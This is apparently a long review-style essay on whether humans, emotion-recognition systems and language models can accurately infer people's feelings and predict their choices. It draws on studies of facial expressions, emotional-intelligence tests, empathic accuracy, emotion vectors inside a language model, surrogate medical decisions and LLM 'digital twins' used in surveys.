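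Her own report seems the best standard, because she is the one who had the feeling. According to *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds and Prosocial Outcomes*, the standard for thoughts and feelings more or less has to come from the person who has them. But she may have forgotten how she felt a week later, or may not want to admit that she enjoyed the sandwiches.

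A fast heartbeat can come from fear, anger or climbing stairs. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, note that bodily measures, though they sound more objective, do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. They argue that every available standard for checking what a person feels depends partly on someone's judgment, and that what researchers call accuracy in this field is agreement between judges.

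Most systems that recognise emotions learn from the judgments of observers, because large collections of recordings usually come with observers' labels and few come with the speakers' own. A program of this kind adjusts itself to make its errors on the labels small. If it minimises the average squared error, its best answer for a recording x is the average label that observers give to recordings like x:

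f(x) = E[ observers' label | x ].

This formula doesn't include what the speakers felt. If listeners rate brave, joking phone calls at 7 out of 9 for pleasantness, and the callers would have said 3, the program learns to predict 7. Training it on ten thousand more calls labeled the same way would only bring its predictions closer to 7, because it needs reports from the callers to learn to predict 3.

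### Faces

Many people believe that each basic emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this belief, asking how often people make the expected face when they feel the emotion and how often they make it when they don't.

The largest analysis they cite pooled 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, and the figure for individual emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. The correlation between how strongly people made the face and a measure of their emotion averaged 0.32. So faces carry some information about feelings, but people who are angry or sad usually don't make the expected face.

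Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, that when people are angry, they scowl about 25% of the time. A popular article on Pocket, *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, gives about 35%, but that figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

Researchers know less about how often people make these faces without feeling the emotion, because most studies do not report it. That rate matters a great deal when a machine judges emotion from the face alone. Suppose the woman is angry in 100 moments out of 2,000 and scowls in 25 of them. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 1,900 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, that adds 95 scowls. Only 25 of her 120 scowls, or 21%, then come from anger.

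The situation also affects people's facial expressions. Psychologists have often taken a smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of real happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Their smiles depended more on whether they were interacting with the audience than on how happy they said they were.

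People make the expected face for an emotion much more often when researchers ask them to pose it than they do spontaneously. A system trained on posed photographs therefore learns what people think anger looks like.

There is less evidence on culture. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed gasp as a threat, while Americans generally take it for fear. Friends in Europe and the United States greet each other by quickly raising their eyebrows, which is impolite between adults in Japan. But when Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, they found no study that had measured how people in remote, small-scale societies move their faces during an emotion. Researchers had mostly shown these people photographs and asked what the faces meant.

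Later studies support the view that faces vary, but some find more information in them. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed in response to detailed scenarios. They portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderately consistent and distinctive faces. Raters also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenario. *More than just smiling* compared 22 positive emotions and found small differences in expression. For example, raised cheeks were 28% more likely with amusement than across all 22.

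By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network to analyse 45,231 videos of people reacting to things in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished what people felt, more than the six basic emotions would suggest. But a pattern across thousands of videos may still be a poor guide to one person's expression at a particular moment.

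Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, criticise the field for relying almost entirely on asking people to name the emotion in a face. Expressions are supposed to influence what other people do, but researchers rarely measure that influence. Someone might step back from an angry stranger without being able to name the emotion in his face. A machine that learned only from the names people give to expressions would miss this part of how people read one another.

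Still, faces are ambiguous to people too. Barrett and colleagues found that people do not consistently infer the same emotion from the same facial movements. The neighbour would also be guessing if she saw only a photograph of the woman scowling.

### The law on emotion recognition

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In the preamble, the legislators explain that people express emotions very differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary over time. They describe the systems as unreliable, unable to pick out specific emotions, and likely to fail outside the settings their makers tested. Barrett and colleagues found much the same faults with the belief about faces.

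The legislators also objected that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, and could use the results to treat them badly. Even a perfectly accurate system would not remove this objection, and might strengthen it.

Outside workplaces and schools, the Act treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use and requires whoever uses it to tell the people concerned. Its definition covers systems that work from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a chatbot that infers sadness from the woman's typed message would fall outside it. The Act also does not count physical states such as pain and tiredness as emotions.

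### Tests with an answer key

Psychologists use tests of emotional intelligence to measure how well people understand and manage emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five of these tests to six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies in which psychologists first tried out the tests, mostly on students.

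| What the test asks | Who or what decides the answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone in a bad situation should do | Experts | 78% | 52% |
| What someone in a situation probably feels | A theory of what causes emotions | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions someone is feeling | Known patterns of emotional cues | 85% | 67% |
| Which thoughts would help you cope at work | A list of helpful and harmful strategies | 86% | 56% |
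| How to respond to an upset colleague or client | A theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. Even the lowest-scoring model was more than one standard deviation above the human average.

In one test item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer is presumably relief. Alfonso is fictional, so the answer can't be checked against his own report. The test measures whether someone knows what people generally feel in such a situation, or at least what the theory behind the test predicts.

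The items for several of the tests can be downloaded, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But the models did best on the test about coping at work, whose items are restricted by the copyright holder. In another part of the study, ChatGPT-4 wrote new questions for all five tests. Raters found that 88% of its scenarios did not closely resemble any of the originals. When 467 people took both versions, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones. ChatGPT-4 had decided the correct answers to its own questions, so the 63% is how often people agreed with the model.

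This is good evidence that text contains a great deal of general knowledge about emotions. The human scores are also a problem for the view that a machine can't interpret feelings without sharing the experiences behind them, because the students had presumably felt relief, envy and disappointment many times and still didn't match the answer key.

However, the tests leave out much of the work of understanding someone. Whoever wrote the question about Alfonso had already picked out the relevant facts, that the supervisor was unpleasant and has now left. A real Alfonso might mention the departure only in passing, among unrelated complaints. He might also have got on well with the supervisor. Schlegel and colleagues point out that real conversations are often ambiguous or incomplete, and that the tests come from Australia and Switzerland and may not suit other cultures.

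The answer key may not even be right about what would help. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. One option is to cancel the meeting and have coffee with him, and another is to listen until he calms down a little. The key's answer comes from a theory of conflict management. Some colleagues would surely want the coffee, and others would rather be left alone.

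### What speakers and writers reported

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) directly tested whether systems that learn from observers can predict what speakers say they feel. The researchers used observers' labels to train one model on podcast audio and others on the transcripts. They also tested a language model, gpt-oss-20B, without further training.

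The researchers looked at valence and activation, which is how excited or calm someone is. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2 × cov(x,y) / [ var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))² ].

The CCC penalises ratings that are consistently too high or too low, which an ordinary correlation does not. Suppose the woman rates four moments of a day at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and an observer rates them at 3, 5, 7 and 9. The two sets of ratings move together perfectly, so their correlation is 1. Both sets have a variance of 5 and their averages differ by 2, so the CCC is 10/(5 + 5 + 4), or 0.71.

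One set of test recordings contained 273 real monologues of about two minutes each, and the speakers rated their feelings straight after speaking. In the other set, actors performed conversations and rated their feelings later, while watching themselves. The table shows agreement with these self-ratings.

| | Monologues: activation | Monologues: valence | Acted: activation | Acted: valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
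| Human observers | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Model using sound | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Model using words (Longformer) | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| gpt-oss-20B, using words | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

For the real monologues, neither the observers nor the models could tell how excited or calm the speakers felt. The model that used sound had learned how agitated people sound to others, and it agreed fairly well with observers about activation (0.48), but this was almost no help in predicting what the speakers reported. The models' scores for valence were modest and about the same as the observers', though the comparison is rough because the observers rated short segments and the models rated whole monologues.

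The observers did much better with the actors, on both activation and valence. Actors try to make feelings visible, and those who rate themselves from a video may judge what they see on the screen as any other viewer would. If so, rating themselves this way accounts for part of the higher agreement between their ratings and the observers'.

El-Tawil and colleagues also asked gpt-oss-20B to rate how much each subject mattered to the speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. For monologues at level 5, the same model's predictions of valence had a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings. At levels 1 and 2, agreement was close to zero. The model may have given high ratings partly to speeches in which the feeling was obvious, which would make its accurate predictions less surprising. But two other language models did about as well on the most significant monologues. A message about a father's death would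 probably get a 5, so the machine may judge the feeling in it more accurately than in the woman's remarks about the weather.

Results are similar for written posts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled each of their own posts with emotions from a list of 27, or as "neutral". Six other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled each post. Three of the six shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

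The researchers scored each emotion by precision P, the share of an annotator's ticks that the author had also made, and recall R, the share of the author's ticks that the annotator found. They combined these as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose authors tick grief for 20 of their posts and a model ticks it for 30 posts, including 10 of those 20. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 0.4.

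The language models' average F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for people similar to the authors and 0.28 for other people. The models and the similar people had the same precision, 0.38, but the models found half of the emotions the authors had ticked, while the similar people found 29%. Similar people matched or outperformed the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Shared background seems to help people somewhat, but telling the models about the author's background improved their scores only slightly.

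Li and colleagues asked people which emotions they had expressed in their posts. Someone can express delight at a wedding invitation they dread, so these labels are closer to what the writers meant to convey than to what they felt. Even on the easier question of what the writers meant to convey, both humans and machines were wrong most of the time.

### How well people read each other

The psychologist William Ickes developed the best-known method for measuring how accurately people infer one another's thoughts and feelings. He called this skill empathic accuracy. *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts* uses the term "inferential accuracy" instead, because people can use the skill for purposes other than kindness, such as winning at poker.

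In a typical study, two people talk while a camera records them. One of them then watches the recording and, each time it stops, writes down what she was thinking or feeling at that moment. The other person watches it too and guesses what she wrote. Judges compare each guess with her own account and give it 2 points if the content is essentially the same, 1 if it is similar, and 0 if it is different. The guesser's score is the percentage of possible points earned.

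Unlike tests with photographs of faces, the method requires the guesser to follow thoughts and feelings as they change during a conversation. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* compares this to piecing together a film running in someone else's head.

Scores are low even between people who know each other well. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20% when guessing their partner's thoughts. A man guessing ten thoughts could earn that score by getting two right or four half right.

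Other researchers use ratings in place of written thoughts. *Not As Good as You Think?* had people watch a video and move a rating up or down as the speaker's mood seemed to change, then measured their accuracy by correlating these ratings with the speaker's own. People who generally felt more positive emotion described themselves as more empathetic but were less accurate. These results suggest that some people don't know when they are likely to be wrong, as a reliable interpreter should.

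The Ickes scores cannot be compared directly with the language models' scores because the tasks were different, but they do show how low the human standard is. They may also overstate the guessers' accuracy, since the person being read reviews a video of herself, as the actors did.

### One message, two feelings

Some of these errors happen because interpreters miss cues in a message, and others because the message fits more than one feeling. Suppose the woman had looked after her father, who was ill for two years, and a week after his funeral she writes, "It's over at last. I slept for twelve hours and I don't know what to do with myself." She may be relieved, or she may be desolate because caring for him had filled her days and now nothing does.

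A machine that had read a million messages from people in mourning might know that these two feelings are about equally common after a long illness. It would still not know which of them she has. More information will help only if one feeling makes it more likely than the other does:

new odds = old odds × P(fact | relief) / P(fact | desolation).

If she mentions that she isn't eating much, and this is equally common in both states, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay even. The length of her father's illness doesn't help much either, since a long illness would give her more reason for relief but also leave more of her day empty. A recording of her voice might show only that she is tired. But if she adds that she has booked a week at the seaside, and relieved people are four times as likely to do this, the odds of relief become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

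The simplest way to find out is to ask her whether it feels like a relief or whether the quiet is worse. This works only if the machine assumes that people usually describe their feelings fairly honestly, much as it had to assume that they usually take the mug they want. She might say it is both, and then a system that has to choose one label would be wrong whichever it picked.

A neighbour who has only the message faces the same two possibilities. If she nursed her own father and felt relieved when he died, she may notice only one of them.

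### Emotions inside language models

Since 2025, researchers have looked inside language models to see how they represent emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" or "calm", with a character who feels that emotion. They then recorded the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes the stories. For each emotion e, they calculated

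v(e) = average over stories about e − average over all the emotions.

The researchers call the result an emotion vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activity. To see whether the model is representing desperation in a new text, they measure how far its activity points in that direction.

The vectors have a structure similar to people's judgments about emotions, much as GPT-4's colour ratings resembled people's. Human ratings of valence correlated at 0.81 with the direction along which the vectors differ most, and ratings of how intense or calm an emotion is correlated at 0.66 with the next. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this very surprising, since simpler programs that only record how people use words might show the same structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found the valence pattern in two smaller models, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B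 and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

These vectors come from stories whose author states what the character feels, so they differ from labels that observers put on a recording. A novelist can tell the reader that a woman joked about the sandwiches while feeling empty, and a diarist can write the same about a real person. A machine can therefore learn from text that outward behaviour and feelings sometimes differ, even if the text can't show whether they differ in a particular case.

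One of the experiments shows why it is hard to say whose feeling a model is representing. A user writes that she feels great after a dose of the painkiller Tylenol took all her pain away, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, activity in the direction for "terrified" rose. Since the user is not terrified, the model seems to be representing how serious the situation is, or preparing an alarmed reply.

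In dialogues, the model kept the current speaker's emotion separate from the other speaker's. When a passage described one person as calm and another as upset and later mentioned one of them again, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active again. Sofroniew and colleagues could not find a lasting record of how a character feels, though. They trained a program to detect the emotions of speakers who were hiding them, and it chose correctly among 15 emotions 76% of the time. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotion in them, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues it was trained on.

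A representation like this can affect what a model writes. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened emotion vectors, the model's stated preferences and behaviour changed. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) controlled which of six basic emotions a model expressed in English by adjusting groups of its internal components. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their findings do not imply that the model experiences emotions.

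A model can also represent an emotion without using it to answer a question. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) examined this in two Qwen2.5 models as they judged whether texts were positive or negative. The models' emotion directions contained much of the information needed for the task, though a program that read their whole internal state did better. Giving the emotion information to a separate program that corrected the models' answers helped in some cases, so at least there, the mistakes did not come from a lack of information about the feeling.

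## Predicting what a particular person would choose

Premise 5 of the case against the machine is that an interpreter is unreliable when it lacks information. One way to test this is to compare how well different interpreters predict a particular person's choices. Relatives have known the person for years, strangers can imagine being in that person's position, and a language model may have only an interview or a list of survey answers.

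A reliable interpreter is right often enough, even on new cases, and reports lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. Its confidence should match its accuracy, which statisticians call calibration. If it makes a hundred predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct.

### Scoring predictions about inconsistent people

People do not always agree with themselves. Suppose the woman answers 100 survey questions, answers them again two weeks later, and gives the same answer to 80. An interpreter that matched 72 of her first answers did almost as well as she did. Researchers often adjust for this by dividing the interpreter's score by the person's own consistency:

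normalised accuracy = accuracy / agreement with oneself.

Here that gives 72/80, or 90%.

An interpreter can predict a person's answers more accurately than she repeats them herself. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each time she has a 90% chance of giving her usual one. If she answers the questions twice, her answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while an interpreter that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time.

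A normalised score can also make a poor interpreter look good. If an interpreter gives everyone the most common answer to each question and gets 59 out of 100 right, its normalised accuracy is 59/80, or 74%, even though it knows nothing about the woman. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59 and her own consistency of 80 an interpreter closes. For the one that scored 72, this is (72 − 59)/(80 − 59), or 62%.

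### Relatives

When a patient cannot make decisions and has left no instructions, most US states tell doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. In each study, patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations. For example, patients were asked whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped while they were in a coma after a stroke and unlikely to wake up. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers.

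Surrogates correctly predicted what patients would choose about 68% of the time, based on 19,526 predictions across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with individual results ranging from 33% to 100%.

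Even a high score can mean that a surrogate knows little about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients considered whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 192 of the answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "drug" every time would have been slightly more accurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

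κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Patients and surrogates each chose the drug 97.5% of the time, so their answers would have matched 95.1% of the time by chance (0.975² + 0.025²). They actually matched 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This kappa depends on very few people, because only five patients refused the drug. Still, it was the highest kappa among the four situations in the study, even though the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall.

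The evidence is mixed on whether discussing treatment beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it made no difference. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. That would make their calibration worse, since they would be more confident but no more accurate. But in a 1994 study of 50 pairs, included in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate. The benefit may depend on whether the conversation covered the decision that later came up.

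### A rule that ignores the individual

Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a simple rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

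The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the situations with enough data to test the rule were easier to judge. Many of these situations described the chance of recovery in words such as "unlikely", so the researchers had to decide how the rule applied.

This result counts against the simplest form of premise 5. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet it predicted as well as people who had known the patient for years and shared most human experiences. However, the rule and the surrogates may have been wrong about different patients. A daughter might know that her father held the unusual view that he would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma, but the rule is always wrong about such a patient.

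Shalowitz and colleagues proposed improving the rule with data on how people's wishes vary with age, religion and other characteristics, in a tool called a patient preference predictor. In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease gets pneumonia. A doctor enters these facts into a computer, which might report that 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics. The researchers expected a refined tool to predict patients' wishes more accurately than surrogates do, but they had not built one.

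An accurate tool could still be the wrong way to decide. Patients may care more about who makes the decision than about what it is. Deciding may help some relatives come to terms with what has happened, while others may find it a terrible burden, and it is unclear from the few studies of this which is more common. One could also object that the man with pneumonia would be treated according to other men's values, but a surrogate's prediction has a similar problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests, based on interviews and tests, that people believe they should follow their partner's wishes but cannot entirely put aside their own.

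Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that the computer could advise surrogates or replace them, or that people could choose between the two in advance. The last option respects the wishes of anyone who records a choice, but many people never do.

### Imagining and asking

The surrogates who could not put aside their own wishes may have been simulating their partners. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reported 25 experiments on whether telling people to imagine another person's perspective makes them better at judging what that person thinks or feels. Participants judged a range of people, including spouses, friends and strangers.

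Telling participants to imagine the other person's perspective didn't help. Eyal said in Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Don’t Assume How Someone is Feeling, Just Ask* that, if anything, it made people less accurate overall and occasionally more confident. Talking to the other person about their opinions before predicting them did help. The experiments show that trying harder to imagine someone's perspective is a poor substitute for asking, but they don't show that imagining it is useless, because participants who received no instruction may have been doing it anyway.

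Going through the same experience seems to help more than imagining it. In another set of experiments, people predicted a stranger's emotional reactions to 50 pictures substantially more accurately when they looked at the pictures themselves than when they watched the stranger's face. This is good evidence for premise 2, that people can use their own responses to reduce the information they need. A machine that had no response to the pictures would need someone else's ratings of them.

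One other person's rating can be enough to predict how much someone will enjoy an experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to the magazine Time, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite things. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. All of them then went on the date and reported how much they enjoyed it.

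The women who saw the other woman's rating made more accurate predictions. The researchers got the same result when 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by another student. According to Harvard University's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concluded that another person's enjoyment of an experience is a better guide to your own than any description of it. Most participants and independent judges had expected information about the event to produce better predictions.

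Only 25 women made predictions about the speed dates, and people probably agree more about who is pleasant company for five minutes than about whether coriander tastes good. Still, the women with the profile were predicting their own feelings, so they did not have to adjust for differences between themselves and the person they were simulating. The other woman's rating was external information that a machine could use just as well, although someone had to go on the date to provide it.

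### Simulating a thousand people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much a language model can learn about a person from an interview. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on current issues. The participants then took surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the surveys and games.

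The researchers gave a language model different information about each participant and told it to answer as that person would. They call the results simulations, but the model could have produced them through theory-based inference, without having the person's reactions itself. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. The researchers never gave the model the person's answer to the question it was predicting, and they removed 27 questions that were too similar to ones in the interview. The last column divides each score by the participants' own consistency.

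| Information about the person | Correct answers | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| None (the most common answer every time) | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

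Demographic facts added only about one percentage point to the score from guessing the most common answers, while the interview added ten. The model with both the interview and the survey answers scored 72.8%, which is 67% of the way from the score for guessing the most common answers (59.3%) to the participants' own consistency (79.5%).

An earlier version of the study gave 85% for the interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was also a normalised score, and that demographic facts alone gave about 70%.

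The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If a participant mentioned being a full-time student, for example, the model could infer that they probably did not have a supervisor at work. Interviews were more useful for predicting facts about people's lives, while survey answers were more useful for predicting their attitudes. The model still got 67.1% right with a random 80% of the transcript removed.

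Park and colleagues also tested calibration, by having the model state a probability for each possible answer for 200 of the participants. They scored these with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question can be written as

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the model gave to "yes" and o is 1 if the person said yes and 0 if not. A model that gives "yes" an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. To see how much the model knew about individuals, the researchers compared its average penalty with the penalty for always stating the proportion of the sample that gave each answer:

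skill = 1 − (model's penalty / penalty for stating the proportions).

With demographic facts alone, the model could predict little about each person, and its skill was 0.03. Its skill was 0.21 with the interview and 0.28 with the interview and survey answers. In all three cases, the model's confidence matched its accuracy very closely. Missing information therefore made the model less accurate but not overconfident, at least on ordinary survey questions.

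Three of the researchers helped found Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation, and a fourth owns part of it. They collected the data before the company existed but revised the study afterwards. A conventional statistical model scored almost the same as the language model (72.6%) using survey answers and demographic facts, though it had to be trained on other participants' answers to each question.

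### Digital twins and new questions

A digital twin is a model built from one person's data to answer new questions on their behalf. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a widely used dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and prices. In an early test, twins built from this dataset had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalisation.

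Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, inviting the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They compared the answers of 1,784 participants with those of their twins on 164 measures. They calculated accuracy as 1 minus the size of the error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's across participants.

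| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers hardly improved accuracy over the 14 demographic facts. They helped the model tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, and be wrong by 1 each time. A model given all their answers might predict 3 and 5. It is still wrong by 1 each time, but it correctly predicts that the second person feels less in control.

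Newer models did not do much better. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any version was 0.232. A summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full text, so the problem was not simply too much text.

Park and colleagues' results look far better, partly because their questions were closer to the information they gave the model. Someone's views on abortion are a good guide to their views on premarital sex, but a personality test may be little help in predicting whether they would apply for a job if the employer used an algorithm to hire people. When Park and colleagues tested economic games instead of attitudes, giving the model interviews and surveys did not reduce its average error either.

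Other studies also find that twins do well on cases similar to their data and much less well on other cases. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a system on 30 new people and 20 new products, and what it had learned carried over to both. But the questions were all about prices, and the researchers do not claim that the system would work for other kinds of question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers from before 2023 in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, to predict their later answers. The overall pattern of answers became more realistic, especially on stable attributes and values, but predictions for individuals remained limited.

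Models can also have low average errors without learning about anyone in particular. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models' predictions of people's personalities often stayed close to the population average, which is a safe guess for most people but a bad one for anyone unusual. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

### Flattened differences

Pew Research Center, which regularly surveys Americans, tested whether twins could replace survey-takers. According to its *Methodology* (2026), it made a twin for each of several thousand people in three surveys from early 2026 by giving Claude Opus 4.6 an extended profile of that person. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that, across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from people's by an average of 12 percentage points.

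The twins often agreed with each other far more than people do. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins said China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries. Among people, 42% said so, while 24% said both benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% said the United States benefits more.

An interpreter can make this mistake because it lacks information. Suppose 42% of people give one answer, no other answer is as popular, and the interpreter knows nothing that would help it tell people apart. Its best guess for every individual is the 42% answer. That guess will be right as often as possible, but it also means predicting that 100% of people agree. This is true whether or not the interpreter has human experiences.

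Park and colleagues' results support this explanation. The spread of the language model's answers was 0.70 times that of people's answers when it had only demographic facts, and 0.87 times when it had interviews and survey answers. The conventional statistical model, which also made one best guess per person, had a spread of 0.85 times that of people's answers. More information about individuals therefore restored much of the variety, and the language model with the most information reduced variety no more than the conventional model did.

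Some errors seem to have causes other than missing information about individuals. When Pew asked how well "keeps his promises" describes President Trump, 40% of people chose "not at all well", the most common answer, but only 3% of the twins did. The model seems to be biased against the extreme answer, and its predictions might improve if its designers corrected that bias.

### Unfamiliar groups and events

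The Pew twins were wrong by an average of 12.5 points for white adults and 15.1 for Black adults. Surveys include fewer Black adults, which makes the human results less precise and probably accounts for some of the difference. But the largest average error was 16.1 points, for Republicans, who are a large group. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

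Information about the individuals can narrow such gaps. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts, its accuracy differed by 6.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. With interviews and survey answers, the difference fell to 2.7 points. The groups also differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers, so some people may be harder to predict because they change their answers more often. However, the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew slightly. The study also included few people who had not finished high school (2.3%, against a target of 10.6%), so its evidence is weakest for one of the groups this concern is about.

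Some of the Pew twins' errors were about recent events. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), 37% of Americans approved of Trump's performance in January 2026 and 34% did in April. Among the twins, approval was 46% both times, close to the real figure of 47% at the start of his term. The twins were nearly right about Democrats, but 88% of the Republican twins approved in April, compared with 69% of real Republicans. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that twins tend to exaggerate the differences between groups.

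Someone who had not seen the news for a year might have made the same mistake about Republicans, and a recent poll would correct it. The machine is unreliable here because its answers gave no sign that they were out of date. A twin that has to choose "approve" or "disapprove" cannot indicate its uncertainty. Park and colleagues found that their model gave well-calibrated probabilities when asked for them, but they tested it on long-standing survey questions, so it might still be overconfident about changes since its training.

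A model's results on well-known experiments can also be a poor guide to how it does on new ones. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected for them. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a new one, probably because their training data included descriptions of the published experiment. The twins also answered factual questions too well, because the model failed to set aside knowledge that the people it was simulating didn't have.

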